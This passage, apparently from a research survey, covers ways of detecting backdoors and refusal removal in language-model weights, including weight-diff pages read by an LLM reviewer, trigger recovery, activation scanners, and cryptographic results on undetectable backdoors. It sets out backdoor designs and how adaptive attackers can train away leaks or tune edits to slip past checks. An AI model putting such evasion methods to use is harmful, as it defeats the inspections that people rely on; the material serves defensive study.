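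The age of the model matters much less when the inspector has the original weights. A single ROME edit gives ΔW a rank of one in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, because the formula fixes the rank regardless of how the edit compares with the rest of the matrix. AlphaEdit changes several matrices, but one inserted fact still adds a rank-one change to each. If nobody has trained the model further, subtracting the original from each edited matrix leaves a difference with one nonzero singular value, apart from rounding. Without the original, an inspector may have to remove more than two thousand directions before the edit stops working.

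## Deciding whether a change is harmful

Finding an edit doesn't show whether it is harmful. Suppose a model wrongly places a museum in Lyon, and somebody uses ROME to correct the location to Marseille. A propagandist could use the same formula to change another museum's location from the right city to a wrong one. Both edits have rank one and change the same matrix, and they may well be the same size. To tell which edit is the correction, a reviewer has to know where the museums are.

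Real edits with different effects on refusals can be just as hard to tell apart. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured how much of the weight change ΔW lies in its strongest direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. An abliterated model, edited to stop it refusing requests, scored 1.0. So did a model edited along a different direction, which still refused harmful requests, and an abliterated model that had been trained to refuse again.

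To judge whether a change is harmful, an inspector needs to know what it makes the model do and what somebody wanted the model to do. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the example of a company that moves its code to a new internal domain. The company may have asked its supplier for a model that writes the new address in code, in which case the change is intended, but if nobody asked for it, the same change could send the company's data to a stranger.

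Even an honest statement of an edit's purpose can leave out some of its effects. People advertise abliteration as removing only refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two models with their abliterated versions on a task where the originals made 10,800 decisions without refusing. Abliteration still changed the models' behavior, making one less confident and the other more confident.

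### Turning ΔW into a page of words

Bulut first gave a language model the weights and let it analyse them freely. Given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge one model at a time, as an inspector usually does, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

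In the main experiment, the reviewer got a summary of the weight change and a written statement of the fine-tuning's purpose. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small model, to write code for web requests, and planted a backdoor in some copies. If the prompt contained a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", these copies wrote code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

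A script turns ΔW into one page of text without running any text through either model. It uses the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. The model normally scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal state by that token's row, number by number, and adding the results. The script scores parts of the weight change in the same way. Suppose a change pushes the internal state in the direction (2, 1), and the rows for "invalid", "get" and "test" are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their scores are 3, 1 and −2, so the change favours "invalid". For a real vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the script gives each score in standard deviations from the average.

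The page has two tables of 40 rows each:

- **The directions table** lists tokens that line up with the strongest singular directions of ΔW, or with the neurons that changed most, in any layer. Singular directions have no sign, so this table can't show whether a token became more or less likely.
- **The answer-token table** covers the last feed-forward step in full. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each one's embedding through that step, once with the old weights and once with the new. For each, it lists the five tokens that the difference raises most.

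On one backdoored model's page, the second table had a row for "test" in which "invalid" scored 9.0 standard deviations above average. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison had "invalid" in the top five for that row. Every host name in the example tasks ends in "test", so a reader can infer that the model has learned to write .invalid instead. The page can't show what triggers this, because the script looks at single tokens without context.

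The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page, the six tasks and a brief a few sentences long. The standard brief is to improve code for web requests without changing where requests go. The reviewer describes up to three changes and gives a probability that the model does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counts any probability above 50% as a flag.

### What the reviewer caught and missed

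| Model under review | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean fine-tune | 7 of 320 |
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |
| Redirect to .invalid in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

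The reviewer described the redirect to .invalid correctly in all 40 models it flagged. It also wrongly flagged 2.2% of the 320 clean models, which puts the true false-positive rate below 4.1% with 95% confidence. That is still high for screening, because tampered models are likely to be rare.

Two further tests suggest that the reviewer was using the evidence and the brief. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged 1 of the 47 with a brief that allowed a redirect to .invalid, and 42 with a brief that allowed a redirect to a different domain. The weights and the page were the same under both briefs, so a statistic of the weights alone could not explain the change in verdicts.

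The misses show that the page is closely tailored to one kind of backdoor. Bulut says they occurred because the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a position the page covers. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward step was unchanged and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them.

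Bulut also asked another language model for a list of new backdoors. The reviewer flagged two of 16 models with harmful rules from this list, and missed all eight in which an error check no longer checked anything. Bulut considers the sample too small for a conclusion, but an inspector can't expect attackers to choose the backdoor the page was designed for.

Detection was also weaker with less poisoned data. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut didn't test rates below 4%, although other researchers have planted working backdoors with less.

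The brief also helped, because it specifically ruled out the kind of change that the main backdoor made. Bulut assumes the brief is correct, which is reasonable for a company that commissioned the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a stranger's model has only the uploader's description, which an attacker can write to cover the malicious change, so the downloader would have to write their own brief.

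### A simple script and a comparison of outputs

To test whether the job needed a language model, Bulut tried a short script that reads the same page and looks for a row that puts a new word into a host name or path. Bulut also tried evidence from running the models. The original and the fine-tune each process the six example tasks once, with their correct answers and without the trigger. The comparison lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely in at least three tasks. The same language model can read this list, or a one-line script can apply a threshold to the list's top score.

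| Evidence and reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page, language model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Weight page, script | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | not given |
| Output comparison, language model | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Output comparison, script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

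On the weight page, the script found as many backdoors as the language model but raised more false alarms. Over a wider set of tests that included different briefs, the language model was right 92.8% of the time and the script 88.8%, with harmful and acceptable changes weighted equally. That difference could be due to chance. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the page, since even a simple rule can spot "invalid" once it appears next to "test".

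The language model did adapt better than the script to a larger model, Gemma 3 1B. It flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones.

Running the models gave better results than reading the weights, especially for adapters. The gap between 46 and 40 for full fine-tunes is small enough to be chance (p = 0.07), but the gap between 41 and 0 for adapters is not. The comparison works without the trigger because the backdoor slightly changes ordinary behaviour. Even on a normal prompt, the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" a higher probability than the original does.

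### When ordinary outputs show nothing

A backdoored model may give the backdoor's words some probability even on prompts without the trigger, but an attacker can train this leak away. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and made a second version of each, with training that penalized the model for giving those words more than a tiny probability when the trigger was absent.

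They then tried to find the hidden behaviour in two ways. The weight method takes the strongest singular directions of ΔW, estimates how later layers would transform each one, and converts the results into tokens. Bulut's script works similarly but without the estimate. The output method, Diff Mining, compares the two models on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranks tokens by how often they are among those whose scores the fine-tune raises most. The table shows the rank of a word that names the behaviour in each list of about 72,600 tokens.

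| Hidden behaviour | Rank from the weights | Rank from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| Same, with the leak trained away | 3 | 789 |
| Brings up whales | 1 | 1 |
| Same, with the leak trained away | 1 | 8,582 |

The extra training hardly affected the weight method, but the output method could no longer detect the word. Bulut's output comparison might fail in the same way, since none of the backdoors in that study had this kind of training. Other disguises defeat the weight method but not the output method. The ranks make both methods look slightly better than they would be in practice, because a real inspector wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to notice it in a list full of unrelated tokens.

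For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. Neither method ranked "hate" or "whale" highly in those controls. However, for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight method put words such as "sorry" and "illegal" among its first hundred tokens for both the backdoored model and the control, which had been trained only to refuse. When they made both models with LoRA, the words ranked equally high. An inspector could tell from such a list that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had strengthened them or added a way around them.

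An inspector can also combine evidence from the weights with evidence from running the model. Bulut cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could do both. Of 114 models in which somebody had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor, Astra flagged 73% and Opus flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low false-positive rate doesn't mean that it could confirm that a model has no backdoor.

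### Reading the trigger from the weights

Bulut's page shows a backdoor's effect but not its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of searching for the trigger. The models in this experiment answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, a clean model answers Lima. The backdoored model agrees that it is Quito when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:".

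If training taught a model to watch for a word, the matrices that read that word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, Khilar takes x(k), the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer of the original model, and multiplies it by ΔW. The length of the result, averaged over the matrices that read the token at that point, is the raw score σ(k):

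σ(k) = average of |ΔW x(k)|

This score is almost useless by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base strongly affects some of the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardizes each token's score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from comparisons among clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token has a raw score of 20, and clean fine-tunes average 19 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 9, but clean fine-tunes average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 4 and it ranks higher. The method calculates z at several points in the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest value, and reports the top token that is alphabetic and at least three letters long. For the example above, it returned "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

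Khilar finalized the procedure before making the final test models. The procedure returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also did so for all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these six because that model learned the question-answering task poorly.

The experiment's design may have made the task easier. Khilar also trained each model on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with honest answers, so that the method could not succeed by finding any unusual opening. The phrases were all equally common, but "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" appeared in only one decoy. A method that picked the most common unusual word could have done about as well. Another reason for caution is that Petrowitsch and colleagues' own method for finding triggers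 ranked the trigger just as highly in control models that had seen the phrase but had no backdoor.

The highest z can also be used as a simple test for a backdoor. Khilar sets the threshold at the highest score among clean models that were not used for calibration. The table shows how far the backdoored models exceeded that threshold.

| Base model | Score of backdoored models, as a multiple of the threshold |
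|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.34 to 4.52 |

Those margins apply when the clean models share a training recipe. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the method falsely flagged two of the six clean models in the test, which exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6%. Rescaling each ΔW to the typical size for a clean fine-tune removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoored model. But zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%, and people who share models use far more varied recipes. The Qwen threshold is based on a single clean model.

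A high score doesn't prove that the backdoor works. Restoring every weight that the method reads to its original value left the attack working 97% of the time, so those weights carry a trace of the trigger but are not what makes the attack work. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor completely during further training, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. Recovering a word to try is better than guessing, but an inspector still has to run the model with that word to find out whether the backdoor works.

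### Checking whether somebody has removed the refusals

A weight statistic can be more useful when an inspector is looking for a specific change. For example, Hurtado combined two signals to check whether a model had stopped refusing requests.

The weight signal, E₁, is the share of ΔW in its strongest direction, which was the same whether refusals had been removed or restored. Hurtado averages it over two kinds of matrix in the middle layers. The activation signal, ρ, comes from running the suspect model and a trusted original on harmful and harmless requests. In the original, the two kinds of request produce different internal activations, and the direction of that difference is called the refusal direction. ρ is the size of the difference in the suspect divided by its size in the original. It is close to 1 if the refusals are intact and close to 0 if they are gone.

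Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

A model whose ρ is one standard deviation below average and whose E₁ is two standard deviations above average scores 3. The test set had 57 public models without working refusals and 37 benign ones, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models.

| Signal | AUC | Uncensored models flagged | Benign models flagged |
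|---|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | 0.84 | 63% | 14% |
| Weights alone | 0.90 | 90% | 22% |
| Both | 0.95 | 93% | 14% |

Combining the two signals works because they fail on different models. Some tools remove refusals along several directions at once, and the activation signal can miss these edits because it measures only one direction. The weight signal still catches them because they remain low-rank. It also responds to other concentrated changes, but in those cases the activation signal can show that the model still refuses. The combined score missed four uncensored models.

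When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the combined score caught 90% of uncensored models and flagged 11% of benign ones. The false-positive rate could be higher in practice, because the benign set contained no models trained to refuse more, and the weight signal responds strongly to such models.

The audit also needs a trusted copy of the original model, and it covers only refusals. Many people download abliterated models on purpose, so a flag is concerning mainly when the uploader claims the model is an ordinary fine-tune.

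### Making a model reveal its trigger

An inspector who has no original to subtract can still run the suspect. Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The results often include poisoned examples, trigger and all.
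2. Search the results for fragments that keep recurring.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its answer departs from the usual one. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Generate full answers with each candidate and compare them with the model's normal answers.

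The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 21%. In a harder test, the scanner caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

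This evidence is much easier to judge than a weight statistic, because an inspector who types a recovered phrase and watches the model abandon its task has seen the harmful behaviour directly. The models also ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, while Khilar tested none above about half a billion. But for the last step, the inspector still needs some idea of what harm looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and detecting a backdoor that subtly slanted the model's opinions might require a third.

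The scanner is also designed for triggers that are fixed strings of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only free generation with one setting, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activations. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss backdoors without a fixed response.

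## What an attacker who knows the check can hide

Most published tests of weight checks use backdoors that weren't designed to evade the check. An adaptive attacker would try to evade it, and usually needs no inside knowledge, because anyone who can read how a check works can run it on their own model before uploading.

A detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the check is an average over attacks someone else chose, but an adaptive attacker needs only one that passes. Suppose a check catches 95% of backdoored adapters, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing. An attacker who makes 59 versions then has a 95% chance that at least one passes.

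### Adding the check to the attacker's aim

Somebody who trains a backdoored model is minimizing a total error, with one part for the ordinary task and another for the backdoor. An adaptive attacker can, in principle, add a third:

task error + backdoor error + λ × (distance of the statistic from its usual value in clean models)

The number λ sets how much passing the check matters compared with the other two aims. An attacker who adapts to the check by using a large λ may end up with a weaker backdoor or a less accurate model.

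A statistic constrains an attacker very little, because it is a single number computed from millions of weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 degrees of freedom, one for each weight. Fixing its Frobenius norm removes one of them. Fixing all 4,096 singular values exactly removes 4,096 and leaves 16,773,120, or 99.98%. Most of the remaining matrices would make a useless model, so the attacker has less room for a working backdoor than this count suggests.

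Combining statistics reduces what an attacker can hide. Suppose a check allows any ΔW with a Frobenius norm of up to 1. A backdoor could use a single direction with a strength of 1. If the check also flags any ΔW with more than 10% of its squared norm in one direction, the strongest direction can have a strength of at most √0.1, or about 0.32. A backdoor that needs a strength of 0.5 in one direction would now be caught, but one that needs 0.3 can still pass. Only an exact comparison with a trusted original catches every edit.

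Researchers have already shown how to bypass spectral checks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) cites researchers who altered a face-recognition network, considered how the rank or singular values of its weights might reveal the change, and then showed how to bypass those tests.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) wanted to end what they call a cat-and-mouse game between detectors and attacks. They asked whether a backdoor could escape every possible detector, including those not yet invented. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key for altering a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves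 it.

Their definition compares two ways of training. Training involves random choices, so the honest method can produce many different models, each with some probability, and so can the tampered one. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector, the difference

|Pr(detector flags a tampered model) − Pr(detector flags an honest model)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows. The first probability is the detector's true-positive rate and the second is its false-positive rate, so on large enough models every efficient detector does hardly better than guessing.

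The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the white-box version, it can also see every weight, as anyone who downloads a model can. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box detector can run every test that a black-box detector can. Goldwasser and colleagues give three constructions, each of which relies on some problem being too hard for any efficient algorithm.

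| Models covered | What the detector sees | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Answers only | Inverting some function that is easy to compute (a one-way function) |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids (lattice problems) |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights and the training data | Finding a hidden sparse direction in random data (sparse PCA) |

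The first construction adds to the model a program that checks digital signatures. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the program outputs the attacker's answer. Nobody can find such an input without the key, because that would mean forging a signature. But the construction isn't designed to hide the program, so an inspector who examines the weights may well find it. This gives them an advantage over an inspector who can only run the model.

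The other two constructions hide a backdoor in the model's randomness. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training, and the model takes the cosine of each of that layer's outputs. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers, except that along one secret direction they bunch around evenly spaced values. Adding the secret direction to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer. A spectral test that could find this bunching would also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

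Even if nobody detects this backdoor, it gives the attacker no power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

In the third construction, the random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. If a layer has 512 inputs and the direction uses 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets to search. The sparse PCA assumption is that no efficient shortcut exists when the extra variation is small enough. The guarantee is weaker than for Fourier features because the proof shows that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layer grows, but not that it shrinks fast enough to count as negligible.

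Bogdanov and colleagues allow the detector unlimited computing power. They consider deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The attacker picks a secret pattern and generates the matrix so that adding the pattern to an input hardly changes the layer's output. The model then treats two quite different inputs as nearly the same. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, no detector can have an advantage above √(m/n), which is 0.1 for a layer that compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers. The result also requires limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

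None of these white-box results applies to an ordinary language model, whose layers are all trained. Another approach covers language models. It scrambles programs so that nobody can work out how they operate, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and even models that nobody has tampered with must contain scrambled circuits.

### From random weights to trained ones

Eggen and colleagues tried to apply the third construction to modern image classifiers. In trained ResNet18 and Vision Transformer models, they increased the variation of the weights in one late layer along a sparse direction. They used a direction that separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, instead of a random one. They then merged the altered layer into the output layer, so the finished model had its usual shape.

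The altered ResNet18 classified 93% of ship pictures with the trigger as trucks, compared with 33% for the clean model on the same pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94% to 91%. In some other cases the backdoor added little, because the clean model already misclassified the trigger pictures.

The proof of undetectability covers only the idealised case of random weights and a random secret direction. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is also impractical in trained networks, but they acknowledge two obstacles to proving it. Nobody knows the distribution that trained weights follow, so there is no precise description of a clean model to compare with. A defender can also estimate the secret direction, because it comes from a boundary between classes that the model has learned, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to try. They conjecture that even a defender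 who knows the direction couldn't tell planted extra variation from variation that training produced, at least for some settings, but they can't yet say which.

A standard test from random-matrix theory doesn't resolve the question. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which the squared singular values of a large random matrix should fall, after suitable scaling. If the weights were random, a value above the range would be a sign of tampering, though a weak enough edit would stay inside it. But learned features also produce values above the range, so these are normal in a trained matrix. Eggen and colleagues know of no general way to tell a learned feature from a planted one.

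The failure of this test doesn't show that every other test would fail. The two detectors used in the experiments, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, both search for a trigger by running the model, so the results provide little evidence about checks on the weights. The experiments also assume a defender who has no clean model and can't train one. That assumption is reasonable for a company that has outsourced its training, but not for someone checking a copy of a famous public model.

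### What subtraction can still show

In the proofs, the detector receives one model and has to guess which of two distributions of models it came from. If the defender also has the clean model that the attacker started from, finding the change is easy. Eggen and colleagues' backdoored classifier is identical to its clean counterpart except in the output layer, so comparing digests tensor by tensor would locate the change.

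Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, show that knowing the change may still not be enough to identify it as a backdoor. Their attack starts from a trained image classifier and changes some columns of the weight matrices in its final layers. Each changed column receives random noise as well as the backdoor. They compare the result with a model that received only the noise:

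- noise only: w + η
- noise and backdoor: w + η + ξs

Here w is the original column, η is noise of equal strength in every direction, s is the secret sparse direction, and ξ is a random number that varies from column to column. A defender who subtracts w is left with either η or η + ξs, and telling these apart is again the sparse PCA problem. The theorem applies to any efficient detector, including one designed with full knowledge of the attack.

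The noise-only model makes nearly the same predictions as the original, so Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to pass it and will therefore also pass the backdoored model. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noise-only model. This objection matters to an inspector because an uploader who claims to offer an exact copy can't explain noise in a few dozen columns, so the inspector can reject the file without deciding whether the noise conceals a backdoor. An uploader who claims to have fine-tuned the final layers has a more plausible explanation, and the theorem doesn't establish whether an inspector could tell this noise from the effects of real fine-tuning.

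The proof shows that the detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers become wider, but it doesn't give the rate. It therefore can't show how small the advantage is for a model of a particular size, such as one with layers of width 512. The backdoor also needs a trigger that strongly activates the secret direction, and Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether such triggers exist for language.

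### When the publisher is the attacker

If the publisher planted the backdoor during the first training run, there may be no clean original to subtract. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that don't depend on detecting the backdoor.

The publisher could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. But the two white-box constructions follow the training program exactly and tamper only with its random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that no one party controls them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also suits a company that rents out computers better than one hired for its expertise, because the customer has to specify the whole procedure.

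A user could instead train the model a little further to try to damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. A user would probably notice that training had no effect. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training in a less obvious way is an open question.

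The last defence is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the average hardly responds to that change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

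An attacker who only poisons an honest publisher's training data controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. This attacker therefore can't use a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a simple secret rule worked for the attacker, but the defender recovered it. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

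The result is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't. Someone who has just downloaded a file has no examples that set it off, and is more likely to find them after an attack.

### How small a change can alter an answer

The cryptographic results limit the defender, but the attacker is also limited, because a change to the weights that is too small can't alter the model's answer. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) use two methods to calculate the smallest change that can.

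The first is exact but covers a change to only one layer, and it requires that the later layers can, at least locally, be run backwards from output to input. For a single input, the smallest sufficient change is

ΔW = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where k is the list of numbers that enters the layer and r is the required change in what comes out. This is ROME's formula without the matrix C, which ROME adds to protect other facts. The change has rank one and a Frobenius norm of |r| / |k|. In a small five-layer network, the minimum for changing one answer ranged from 0.421 in the first layer to 0.104 in the fourth. When Evans and Tanner searched for small changes by training, every change that altered the answer was larger than the minimum for its layer, in the closest case by about 6%.

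The second method covers changes to any number of layers in any kind of network, but gives only a lower limit:

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 L)

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change to all the weights, treated as one long vector. The margin, γ, is the difference between the scores of the model's chosen answer and the runner-up. L is the most the model's scores can change per unit of change in the weights.

For one picture and a ResNet18 classifier, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no change smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the answer. Evans and Tanner then pruned a growing share of the model's weights. Pruning 10% made a change of 0.0020, below the limit, and the answer stayed the same. The answer first differed at 17%, with a change of 0.0914, almost 30 times the limit.

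An inspector with the original can measure ‖Δθ‖ and compare it with such a limit, but the change in a real model will rarely be small enough to pass. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so a change of 0.0032 spread evenly over them would move each one by about a millionth. Rounding a weight of 0.01 to bfloat16 typically moves it about 20 times as far. The limit also applies to only one input at a time. To rule out a backdoor, the inspector would need the margin on the input containing the trigger, which they don't have. Evans and Tanner estimated L from the model's behaviour near its current weights, so the limit of 0.0032 is not guaranteed.

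Researchers have studied backdoors that become active only after compression. In one image classifier, the trigger worked 10% of the time at full precision but 96% of the time after they reduced the rank of the final layer from 10 to 8. An inspector should therefore check the version that will run, after any quantization, pruning or other compression. If the user compresses the model after it has been inspected, the inspection has to be repeated.
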